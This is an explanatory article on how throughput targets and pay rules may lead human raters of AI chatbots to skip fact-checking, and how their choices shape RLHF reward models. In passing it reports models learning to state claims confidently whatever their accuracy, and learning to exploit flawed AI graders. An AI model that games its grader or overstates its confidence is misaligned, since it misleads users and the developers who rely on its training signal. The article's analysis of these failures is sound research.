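# Throughput targets and speed bonuses as reasons for AI raters to skip fact-checking

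## How ratings are timed, paid for and turned into a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers. In a common task, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers use large numbers of these choices to train a model to write answers that people will prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use ratings to measure how good a model already is.

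A rater can choose between two answers just by reading them, or can check them first. Checking here means testing an answer against something outside it, by looking up a claim, opening a cited source or running the code. This takes time, and most raters work under some arrangement that gives them a reason to hurry. People who study the problem disagree about how this affects ratings. Some think raters pass plausible wrong answers because the pace of the work leaves no time for checking. Others think people trust confident prose however long they have, and still others think the firms' quality controls make up for the haste. Judging between these views requires knowing how a rater's choice changes a model and who decides how long raters have.

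### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks when the first telegraph message crossed the Atlantic by cable, and the model writes two answers. The first is "The first message crossed on 27 July 1866, when the steamship Great Eastern landed the cable at Heart's Content, Newfoundland." The second is "I think 1858. A cable laid that summer worked for a few weeks before it failed, though I'm not certain of the exact date." The second answer is correct. The first is wrong, although the Great Eastern did land a cable at Heart's Content that day, and it was the first transatlantic cable to last.

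A rater reads two responses and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly she prefers it. In HelpSteer3, a public set of 40,000 rated pairs that NVIDIA used for its model *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the scale runs from –3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the resulting record as a prompt, a pair of responses, and an indication of which one the person preferred. The record usually leaves out how the rater reached her choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the datasets open to researchers often include a timestamp but seldom the time on task, the workload or the breaks. Without the time on task, a choice that took forty seconds can look the same as one that took twenty minutes.

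The developer then trains a reward model on the comparisons. This is a second model, whose job is to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical treatment of paired contests, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

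Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. Suppose 60 raters in 100 pick the 1866 answer, which is wrong, and 40 pick the 1858 answer, which is right. Training moves the scores until the predicted chance matches the observed share, which puts the wrong answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, ahead. A split of 75 to 25 would put it 1.10 points ahead.

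In practice, a developer rarely collects a hundred opinions on one pair. The reward model is trained on many different pairs, each with one label or a few, and learns whatever the preferred answers have in common. If confident wrong answers beat hedged correct ones in 60% of such pairs, a reward model that cannot distinguish true from false will learn to score confidence higher by roughly that margin. A reward model that has learned about the 1858 cable may do better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose paper offers a hypothesis about raters under strain but no measurements of its effects, point out that random errors tend to average out as labels accumulate, but errors in a consistent direction do not.

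In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its original behavior. The 0.41 now applies to answers that no person has judged, and training can magnify its effect. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, but the raters' choices still guide the training.

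### What checking involves

To check the telegraph answers, a rater first has to notice which claim decides between them. If she searches for the date in the 1866 answer, she will find many pages that confirm it, because a cable was landed that year. If she is in a hurry, she could stop there, more confident in the wrong answer than she was before. She will find the mistake only if she searches for earlier cables. She will then see sources that call the 1866 cable the first *successful* one, and she will have to decide what the user meant by the first message.

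To check code, a rater has to copy it out of the rating screen, install the right versions of the language and its libraries, supply some input, run the program and compare the result with what the user asked for. One run on easy input proves little, so she also tries an empty file or a negative number, then repeats the process for the other answer. To check a web page, she has to click through it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined a reward model trained on raters' comparisons of how pages look and found that it preferred a page with a stronger layout but broken buttons. Those raters were comparing aesthetics, so the finding isn't evidence that anyone skipped a check, but it does show that a page's appearance reveals little about whether it works.

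To check each source an answer cites, the rater has to open the link, confirm that the page exists and is the work the answer names, and get past any paywall. The rater then has to find the relevant passage and read enough around it to see whether it supports the claim or is only about the same subject.

A rater can estimate how long it will take to read two answers, but not how long it will take to check them. At an ordinary adult reading speed of about 240 words a minute, two 500-word answers take about four minutes, and the rater can see their length before she starts. To check a claim, she first has to find a source that settles it, so a check may take one minute or thirty, and she can't know which in advance. Expertise makes checking faster, and some claims can't be checked without it. Under past instructions, people rating Google's Gemini were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked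 "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Android Authority.

### Pay, clocks and who sets them

Contracts between developers and the firms that supply raters are mostly private, and their terms vary. The last column below therefore lists the party able to set each term, which may not be the one that does so in a given project.

| Arrangement | Meaning | Who can set it |
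|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | A fixed payment for each finished task, whatever time it took | The outsourcing firm, within the price the developer pays |
| Hourly pay with a throughput target | A wage by the hour, plus a required number of tasks per hour or a maximum average time per task | The firm sets the wage; the target can come from the firm or the developer |
| Task timer | A countdown on a single task, after which the task may close or the pay may stop | The developer or the firm |
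| Average handling time | The mean time a rater takes per task over a shift or a week | The firm measures it; either party can set the ceiling |
| Speed bonus | Extra pay for finishing more tasks, or finishing them sooner | Usually the firm, which handles the pay |
| Gold question | A task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks to test the rater | The developer or the firm, whichever can vouch for the answer |

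A six-minute limit on average handling time is equivalent to a target of ten tasks an hour. Hourly pay can also become a piece rate if a firm pays only for the time it expects each task to take. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes tasks that arrive with an "average estimated time". The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour. If a firm paid that wage only for the estimated minutes, a task estimated at six minutes would earn the rater $1.50 however long it took. Only 30% of respondents said they were paid for time when no tasks were available, so many already spend unpaid time at their desks.

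AI developers usually hire raters through an outsourcing firm or platform, which mostly controls their pay. Google has used GlobalLogic for Gemini ratings, and OpenAI has used Mercor. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports the findings of Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has spent six years interviewing such workers. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour to US doctors who evaluate AI answers and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Posada argues that a credential raises the advertised rate, but that pay and conditions are still controlled by the platform, whose terms allow it to suspend payment during an investigation and to close an account at once for any reason. A lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor sets contractors' rates, controls their hours, monitors their screens and has deducted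 hours before paying them.

It is harder to tell who sets the time limits. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer who worked through a broker for a leading AI lab blames the client for a steep cut in the time allowed per task, after which tasks that ran over earned nothing. This is one anonymous account, from a worker with less view of the contract than anyone else in the chain. Raters on Gemini have also reported shrinking time limits, including one whose allowance fell from 30 minutes to 15, according to a Guardian report quoted by the sociologist Casilli in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Developers can write conditions into these contracts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 says that the company's procurement contracts with data work platforms contain wellness standards for crowd workers.

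Speed can also count against a rater. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, reviewers on OpenAI projects audit other contractors' work and treat an unusually fast turnaround as one sign that a contractor has let a chatbot do the rating.

### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

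Ratings used for training change the model through the steps above. When ratings are used only for evaluation, the model stays the same, but they can affect people's views on which of two versions is better, whether a release is ready, or how a product compares with its rivals. The raters in NPR's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023) worked on Google's search engine and its ads, earning between $14 and $14.50 an hour through the firm Appen. Google's spokesman for Search described their feedback as part of an evaluation process. Researchers who build benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) also rely on raters, most often one to five per item. According to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, that is often too few to capture how much people naturally disagree.

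A careless choice in an evaluation can make the wrong version win, but a later, more careful test can correct the result. When the choice is used for training, the reward model learns from it, and the error is hard to find afterwards.

The same rating can serve both purposes, however. On LMArena, a public website, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the votes are used to rank the models. NVIDIA used part of a published set of those votes to train the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The voters were unpaid and had no throughput target. If they also favour confident errors, piece rates cannot explain their preference.

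### Where human comparisons still enter training

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 still list human preferences among their training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in the later phase of training, and Google (2026) used the same words in a summary of Gemini's training data for EU regulators. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning, and the Opus 5 system card confirms that hired workers do "preference selection". Sodhi and colleagues describe reward models that learn from millions of human preference judgements. The entries from Google and Anthropic are a line or two long, and give neither the number of comparisons nor how long raters had for each.

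In other cases, machines do the judging instead of people. Developers use unit tests to check code and known solutions to check sums. For open-ended answers, they can have a language model grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a study of this kind of training on medical questions, tried five candidate graders on 40 sample answers and chose the one whose judgements correlated best with a reference, at 0.71 on average. That correlation is strong but leaves plenty of room for error, and the study treats bad grader decisions as something a model can learn to exploit. Developers can also create comparisons without a judge. For part of the *Nemotron-Cascade* data, NVIDIA induced a stronger model to write a bad answer and paired it with a good one from a weaker model, so the label was known in advance.

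Many of these AI graders learned from human judgments. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a reward model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them, and applied it to every pair of answers to each prompt. Sixteen answers would make 120 pairs, far more than anyone would pay raters to read. But the reward model's training followed the HelpSteer3 framework, which uses human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write the rubrics. A rubric earns a reward when it ranks the report that human raters preferred above the one they rejected, and this is the only part of the reward that comes directly from people's comparisons of reports. If the raters chose a report without opening its citations, a rubric that ranks that report first still earns this reward.

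## The view that pace is the cause because checking costs raters pay

People who blame the pace of the work think that most raters could catch a wrong date or a broken function if they looked, and that many would like to. But checking takes minutes. If spending them lowers a rater's earnings or could lose her the job, she will check less often, and wrong answers that read well will win comparisons they should have lost. For this to be the main cause, time limits have to be shorter than a check takes, and raters have to lose pay or risk their jobs by exceeding them. Since 2023, workers, reporters and lawyers have produced a fair amount of evidence on both points, some of it much firmer than the rest.

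### Time limits at Google's contractors

The best-documented time limits are those for raters of Bard, Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation, described raters at Appen and Accenture who earned as little as $14 an hour. Documents Bloomberg obtained set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws, and raters needed no expertise in either. One example in their instructions covered the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

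Three minutes is the low end of a range, and Alba gives no average. But the figure comes from documents rather than anyone's memory, which makes it the most reliable number in the dispute. Two 500-word answers take about four minutes just to read, so a rater with three minutes would run out of time before she finished reading them. Shorter answers might leave her a minute or two for a search.

The most quoted figures come from Ed Stackhouse, an Appen employee who had rated for Google for ten years. In June 2023 he told the British technology site The Register that a rater could get two minutes for something that takes 15 to verify, as Meyer (2023) reports in *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*. *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023) gives the figures as two or three minutes for a task that needs ten. Both are his own estimates, and they describe the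 bad cases, since he says only that raters face them "many times". By either estimate, the rater has less than a third of the time a check would take.

Stackhouse had already written to Congress in May 2023, warning that the speed of the reviews could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. On 31 May Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters, citing business conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board on 14 June, alleging retaliation, and the six got their jobs back before the end of the month. On the day of his September statement, eight members of Congress wrote to nine AI companies about the treatment of data workers. *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023), which announced the letter, covers low wages, unpaid hours and surveillance but does not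 mention time limits.

Documents show that raters had short time limits, but the claim that they were penalized for exceeding them is less certain because it rests on workers' accounts. Stackhouse said an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work for the days or weeks it took someone to fix the problem. Raters could hand back a task they had no time for, but handing back too many could also get them locked out. Google disputed that software automatically flagged raters who exceeded time targets, and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg.

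Accounts from 2025, all from workers, describe similar limits for people who rate Google's newer products. One worker, mentioned earlier, saw the time allowed for a Gemini task fall from 30 minutes to 15. A woman who works on Google projects through GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checks facts all day, with five minutes for each task and a strict handling time that her employer watches closely. Another contractor on Google projects recalled the man in charge of the rating work telling staff at a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". She said his reason was that they did not have the project yet. If she understood him correctly, raters were hurrying to help their employer win a contract, whether or not Google had asked for that speed.

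A threat like that would have been easy to believe. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic cut its raters from about 1,800 in January 2025 to about 1,400 by late May. One contractor whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed called the average estimated time "the almighty driver" because of the layoffs. She said raters could not see how fast their colleagues were working, so they could not tell how fast was fast enough.

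In the survey behind those interviews, 69% of the 160 respondents have average estimated times to meet, and more than half of those say the times are often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skip or escalate tasks at least occasionally because the time is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. But the union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and people with a grievance are more likely to respond. The sample also includes content moderators and search raters, who may never compare two chatbot answers. The survey therefore shows that the complaint is widespread among organized and online US data workers, but it can't show what share of raters work under time limits that rule out checking.

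### Pay that stops before the work does

At Google's contractors, a slow rater mainly fears losing access to work. Elsewhere the clock seems to act on pay directly.

A worker at Telus, another of Google's contractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five minutes to review a YouTube video that might run for three hours. The worker said that anyone who takes ten minutes is paid for five. The worker was partly guessing at how the rule works, but was clear about its effect on accuracy. Other Telus staff in the same interviews reported earning $14 an hour, which would fall to $7 for anyone who took twice the allotted time.

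Scale AI's platform Outlier has drawn the most complaints of this kind. A former worker described projects with a five-minute average on which some tasks were as long as an essay. Certain projects also had a harsher rule than the one at Telus: each task had a maximum time, such as an hour, after which it expired and the worker was paid nothing. A rater who stops to open a source after 50 minutes risks losing the pay for the whole task, so it makes sense for her to submit what she has.

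In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, filed in San Francisco in December 2024, former Outlier worker Steve McKinney made a similar allegation. He alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay on projects that ran past a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that the complaint also alleges Scale allowed too little time for safety work, such as drafting responses to questions about self-harm. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, McKinney's lawyers described "impossible productivity demands" and software that recorded workers' time and every keystroke. Scale has since paid $12.5 million over the claim that it misclassified its workers as contractors,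 according to another law firm's blog, King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Because a settlement ends a case without a ruling, the pay cuts remain allegations.

Glassdoor's *Pitiful pay and lack of tasks*, an anonymous review from November 2025, makes the most direct link between pay and checking. The reviewer, who worked for Outlier, says that the tasks required checking answers against open sources, but that time spent on other web pages, about half the job, did not count as paid work. Nobody has verified the review, and its author was plainly angry with the company. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an AI trainer called John describes a milder rule, under which hours beyond the expected number earned a reduced rate.

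There is less evidence about Outlier's competitors. A suit against Surge AI, whose clients include Meta and OpenAI, alleges that the firm denied its workers the minimum wage, overtime and breaks by classifying them as contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The Texas suit against Mercor alleges that the company deducted hours. Both suits concern raters' pay and do little to show how long raters are allowed to spend on a task.

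None of this evidence includes a true speed bonus. The bonuses in Alba's report were for longer hours, and Appen offered them by email shortly before it dismissed the six raters. Accenture's staff on Bard had to file as many creative responses as they could each day, according to people familiar with the work, but they were writing answers rather than rating them, and Alba mentions no extra pay for volume. Some firms may well pay speed bonuses under unpublished contracts. Whether they do matters little to the argument, because a piece rate already rewards every minute saved. Workers describe losing money or work for being slow.

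### What a check costs at a piece rate

Suppose a platform pays $1.50 for each comparison. Skimming the two answers takes a rater five minutes, and checking them takes another ten. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative, but within the range that workers report.

If a rater only skims, she finishes 12 comparisons an hour and earns $18. If she checks every one, each takes 15 minutes, so she finishes four and earns $6. She could skim two more comparisons in the ten minutes a check takes, so each check costs her $3 in forgone pay, twice the $1.50 she earns for the comparison she is checking.

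She could also check some comparisons and skim the rest. If she checks a share *v* of them, the average comparison takes 5 + 10*v* minutes, and her hourly earnings are

$$E(v) = 1.50 \times \frac{60}{5 + 10v} = \frac{90}{5 + 10v}$$

Checking one comparison in ten lowers the rater's pay to $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. If she checks half, she earns $9. If she checks three in four, she earns $7.20, just under the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, which does not cover independent contractors.

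A firm that wants her to check could try to make carelessness more expensive. Suppose it audits 5% of comparisons for truth, and suppose that skipping the check leads her to a wrong choice 30% of the time. The chance that she skips a check, gets the comparison wrong and gets caught is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. Checking pays only if the penalty *P* is large enough that

$$0.05 \times 0.30 \times P > 3, \quad \text{so} \quad P > 200$$

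The firm would have to take more than $200 from her for one bad choice on a $1.50 task. She earns that much in just over 11 hours of skimming, or from about 133 comparisons. The penalty would have to be larger if checking didn't always reveal the right answer, and would have to exceed $400 if it did so only half the time.

A platform could suspend a rater, which can cost her more than a $200 fine, a penalty no platform would impose. The median respondent in the survey had 29 paid hours a week at $15, so a week's suspension would cost $435. Thirty-one percent of respondents had been suspended, most of them without pay. The threat of suspension is therefore big enough to make checking worthwhile, if raters believed that a false claim was what would trigger it.

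Many raters have little reason to believe that. Only 14% of respondents said that the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, and some never learned why they had been suspended. But a timer runs on every task, so a rater who goes over can be sure that the firm has a record of it. She is certain to lose $3 if she checks, and has a 1.5% chance of losing $200 if she doesn't. Someone who needs the money this week might reasonably skip the check even if the penalty were well above the break-even point.

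### How many checks an hourly target allows

This argument applies less directly to raters on an hourly wage. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic pays its generalist raters from $16 an hour and its "super raters", most of whom have advanced degrees, $20 or more. At $16 an hour, a generalist earns $2.67 for ten minutes of work, whether she spends them opening sources or skimming. If nothing else limited her time, she would lose no pay by checking, and it would be wrong to blame pace for her mistakes.

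A throughput target brings the cost back in another form. If a rater has to finish *N* comparisons an hour, she has 60/*N* minutes for each on average. With a five-minute skim and a ten-minute check, her average time is 5 + 10*v*, which has to fit within that allowance:

$$5 + 10v \leq \frac{60}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad v_{\max} = \frac{60/N - 5}{10}$$

The result is the highest share of comparisons she can check while still meeting the target. It can't fall below zero or rise above 100%.

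| Target (comparisons an hour) | Average time for each | Highest possible checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 70% |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 8 | 7.5 minutes | 25% |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 10% |
| 12 | 5 minutes | 0% |

A manager who raises the target from six comparisons an hour to ten gets two-thirds more comparisons, but raters can then check at most one an hour instead of three, so the possible checking rate falls from 50% to 10%. At twelve comparisons an hour, raters have no time to check any, however conscientious or well paid they are.

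On these numbers, the GlobalLogic contractor with five minutes a task would have time only for the skim and whatever checking fits into it. The Gemini rater whose allowance fell from 30 minutes to 15 could still do a ten-minute check on every task, but would have to skip some slower checks. If setting up and testing a piece of code takes 25 minutes on top of the five-minute skim, a rater who averages 30 minutes a task can test the code every time, but one who averages 15 can test it only two times in five. To tell how much checking was lost when a timer was halved, one also has to know what the raters were supposed to check.

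The formula also assumes that the time limit is an average, which lets a rater save time on easy comparisons and use it on hard ones. If a skim takes five minutes and a check takes ten more, a rater who must average ten minutes per comparison can check half of them, but with a ten-minute countdown on each task she can't check any. Stackhouse's two or three minutes and the expiring tasks at Outlier sound like countdowns, so they would rule out more checking than the table suggests.

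Raters can exceed the ceiling if they work for free, and some will because they want to get the answer right. A Telus worker who takes ten minutes over a five-minute task works five of those minutes unpaid. It is unknown how many raters do this, or for how long. A developer would be rash to rely on it, since these raters earn the least for their time.

### Saving checks for suspicious claims

A sensible rater would skim everything and use her few checks on whatever looked odd, rather than checking at random. If she is good at spotting likely errors, even a low checking rate might catch most of them, and the ceiling in the table would matter much less.

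How much this helps depends on the target. Suppose a rater would choose wrongly in 30 of 100 comparisons if she never checked, as assumed earlier, and that a check always reveals the right answer. At ten comparisons an hour, she has time to check ten of the 100. If she picks them at random, she will prevent three wrong choices on average, or six if her suspicions are twice as good as chance. If her suspicions are perfect, she will prevent ten, and the other 20 will still go through. At six comparisons an hour, she has time for 50 checks, and with perfect suspicions she would catch all 30 errors and have 20 checks left over. So the objection works when the target is loose but mostly fails when it is tight. At twelve an hour it fails completely, because she has no time for any checks.

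Suspicion is also likely to miss some errors, because the ones at issue are plausible and do not look odd to someone skimming. In the telegraph example, a rater with time for one check might well use it on the hedged answer, which is correct, and trust the one that names a ship, a harbor and an exact date. People who blame human judgement argue about whether raters are drawn to confident prose in this way even when they have plenty of time. For the pace argument, suspicion only has to be a poor guide to this kind of error.

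Raters can also hand a hard comparison back. The survey suggests that many do, and it is an honest response to a limit that is too short. But Stackhouse says that too many releases could lock a rater out, so raters have to save those as well. The comparison may then go to another rater who has the same few minutes and is either more willing to guess or out of releases. In that case, the harder a comparison is to check, the more likely it is to be decided by someone who didn't check it.

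### Paying for what is easy to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a general version of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides her effort between several activities, but her employer can measure only some of them and can tie pay only to those. If the employer pays more for a measured activity, the worker does more of it. She also gives up more pay for each minute she spends on anything else, so she does less of the rest. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of schoolteachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores, and who therefore have a reason to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity or creative thinking.

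It follows that an employer who cares about both activities may do better with a weak incentive, or none, on the one it can measure. In the simplest form of their model, pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus *b* for each unit of measured output. For a rater whose employer can measure finished comparisons but not checks, the best bonus is

$$b^* = \frac{B_s - k B_c}{1 + r\sigma^2 m}$$

Here *B*<sub>s</sub> is the value to the employer of one more finished comparison, *B*<sub>c</sub> is the value of one more check, and *k* is the number of checks the rater gives up to finish one more comparison. The denominator accounts for workers' dislike of uncertain pay, and it can shrink the bonus but never change its sign. In it, *r* is how much workers dislike that uncertainty, σ² is the random error in the measurement, and *m* is how much the bonus has to rise to get one more unit of output.

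With the numbers used so far, a ten-minute check replaces two five-minute skims, so *k* is one half. A timer counts finished comparisons almost without error, so σ² is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1. The best bonus is then about *B*<sub>s</sub> minus half of *B*<sub>c</sub>. Suppose an unchecked comparison is worth $2 to the developer and a check is worth $5. The formula gives –$0.50, so the developer should pay nothing extra for speed and would even gain by discouraging it. Paying for speed makes sense only when a check is worth less than two unchecked comparisons. That may be true when raters judge the tone of a poem, but it is hard to believe when they judge the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

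One possible reason for tight targets on factual work is that the party setting them doesn't gain from the checks. A developer that buys comparisons benefits from a more accurate reward model, while the outsourcing firm is paid for what it delivers. If the developer can count comparisons but can't tell which ones a rater checked, the firm gains almost nothing from a check. With *B*<sub>c</sub> near zero, the formula gives the firm a positive bonus for speed, so it is acting reasonably when it presses its raters to hurry. This is an inference about how the contracts work, but it fits the contractor's recollection of a manager who wanted faster times to secure a project.

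In the model, a weak incentive helps only if the worker would do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. If a rater on a flat wage would rather skim slowly than open a source, removing the target will slow the skimming without making the ratings more accurate. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that workers took pride in shaping the AI's answers and felt that unclear and arbitrary metrics kept them from doing the job well, which suggests that some would check if they could. But the workers said this in interviews with a union, and the experiments on time and pay are needed to test what they do when given more time.

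### Guidelines that did not ask for a check

The Bard case has a further difficulty, because the raters who had as little as three minutes also had guidelines that told them how carefully to check. They were to use their current knowledge or a "quick web search" to judge whether an answer was misleading. For helpfulness ratings, the guidelines read, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, an answer about who Michael Jackson was dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines acknowledged the error and called it minor in the context of the question.

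A Bard rater who passed an answer with a false date in it may have had no time to look the date up. Or she may have been following instructions that required only light checking, in which case an extra ten minutes would have changed nothing. Raters worked under the three-minute limit and the light checking standard at the same time, so the Bard record cannot show which of them caused a given error. Google, which says that such ratings do not directly affect its models' output, suggested that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been there to rate tone or presentation. If so, three minutes may have been a reasonable limit for the job Google intended.

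Someone who blames pace can reply that the budget determines both the guidelines and the time limit, since a company that pays for three minutes of work cannot ask for a ten-minute check. This is plausible, but it turns the complaint into one about what developers are willing to pay for. Giving raters more time would then do little unless the guidelines changed too.

At least one change to raters' instructions has also made careful rating less likely, regardless of time limits. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google stopped advising Gemini raters in late 2024 to skip answers beyond their expertise and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training who does this with an answer about drug doses may miss an error in the rest of it, however much time she has. More than four in five survey respondents said they regularly get tasks for which they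 lack adequate training. More time would help some of them, but others would need to be taught how to check.

Cases are better evidence when the instructions called for checking and only time limits or pay discouraged it. Two such cases are the GlobalLogic contractor who checks facts all day in five-minute slots and the Outlier reviewer who had to consult outside sources on unpaid time. Both accounts are anonymous, and neither includes a rating that turned out to be wrong.

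## The view that human judgement is the cause because people trust confident answers

People who blame human judgement expect raters to prefer confident answers with or without time pressure, because readers take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. If the rater in the telegraph example had the whole afternoon and were paid by the hour, she might still pick the 1866 answer, which names a ship and a harbor, over the correct one, which opens with "I think". *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that express doubt, and that models trained on their choices learn to assert by default.

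A rater who hasn't checked the facts still has to choose an answer, and she may choose the one that sounds most confident. Even if she does check, a confident answer may lead her to look up the wrong claim or to stop at the first page that seems to agree.

These possibilities have different remedies, and a little notation keeps them apart. As before, *v* is the share of comparisons a rater checks. Let *a* be her surface preference, the chance that she picks the confident wrong answer over the correct one when she hasn't checked. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of checks that reveal which answer is correct. If a failed check leaves her no wiser than before, the wrong answer wins a share of comparisons equal to

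$$W = a(1 - vd)$$

Suppose raters who don't check pick the wrong answer 60% of the time (*a* = 0.6), and a check exposes the error 80% of the time (*d* = 0.8). A rater who checks one comparison in ten then picks the wrong answer 55% of the time, and one who checks them all does so 12% of the time. In that case more time would solve most of the problem, even though raters lean towards confident answers. But if confident answers are so convincing that a check exposes the error only 30% of the time (*d* = 0.3), a rater who checks everything still picks the wrong answer 42% of the time. To show that pace matters little, people who blame human judgement need evidence that *d* is low, because a high *a* is compatible with either view.

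### What an overall score leaves out

The best-known evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), in which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran two experiments with raters hired through Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

The first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Some were human-written references, and the rest came from four then-current models, MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct, and Cohere's Command 6B and 52B. One group of raters marked whether each output had any of ten types of error, including factual errors, inconsistency with the request, refusal to answer, repetition and bad formatting. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Together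 the raters produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

Hosking and colleagues then asked how well the errors marked by one group predicted the scores given by the other. They used a Lasso regression, which predicts the score *S* of an output as

$$\hat{S} = b_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i e_i$$

*e*<sub>i</sub> records whether the output contains error type *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the number of points that error takes off the score. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict the scores. A Lasso also penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes the weak ones to exactly zero and leaves a short list of errors that matter.

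Six of the ten types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four types occurred in less than 1% of outputs, too rarely to have much effect on the scores. People scoring overall quality therefore deducted more for refusals than for factual errors.

They may not have minded the false statements, or they may not have noticed them. Measurement noise may also explain some of the gap between refusal and factuality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the error raters agreed at 0.94 about refusals but only 0.64 about factual errors, which take much more effort to confirm. A regression tends to give a noisy measurement a small weight even when the thing measured matters a lot.

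The study also included some answers written for a different prompt, to test attention. Raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a true statement false and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error.

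### How tone changed the errors raters found

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 outputs, using hidden instructions to control their tone. They told the model to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A fifth set of outputs had no such instruction. Outputs from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat replaced the human-written references. Separate groups of raters marked errors, gave overall scores, and judged how assertive and complex each answer was.

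A hidden instruction can change how accurate an answer is as well as how it sounds. The three researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each error type to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each side marked as factually wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
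| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowd found more than three times as many in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. In assertive answers, the crowd marked factual errors at about one-eleventh of the researchers' rate. Inconsistency errors followed the same pattern. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd marked. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they probably contained fewer claims to get wrong, but raters still marked them as wrong more often than answers in an ordinary tone.

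Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). Raters may have liked answers because they were assertive, or called them assertive because they liked them. The assertive answers may also have been better in other ways. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

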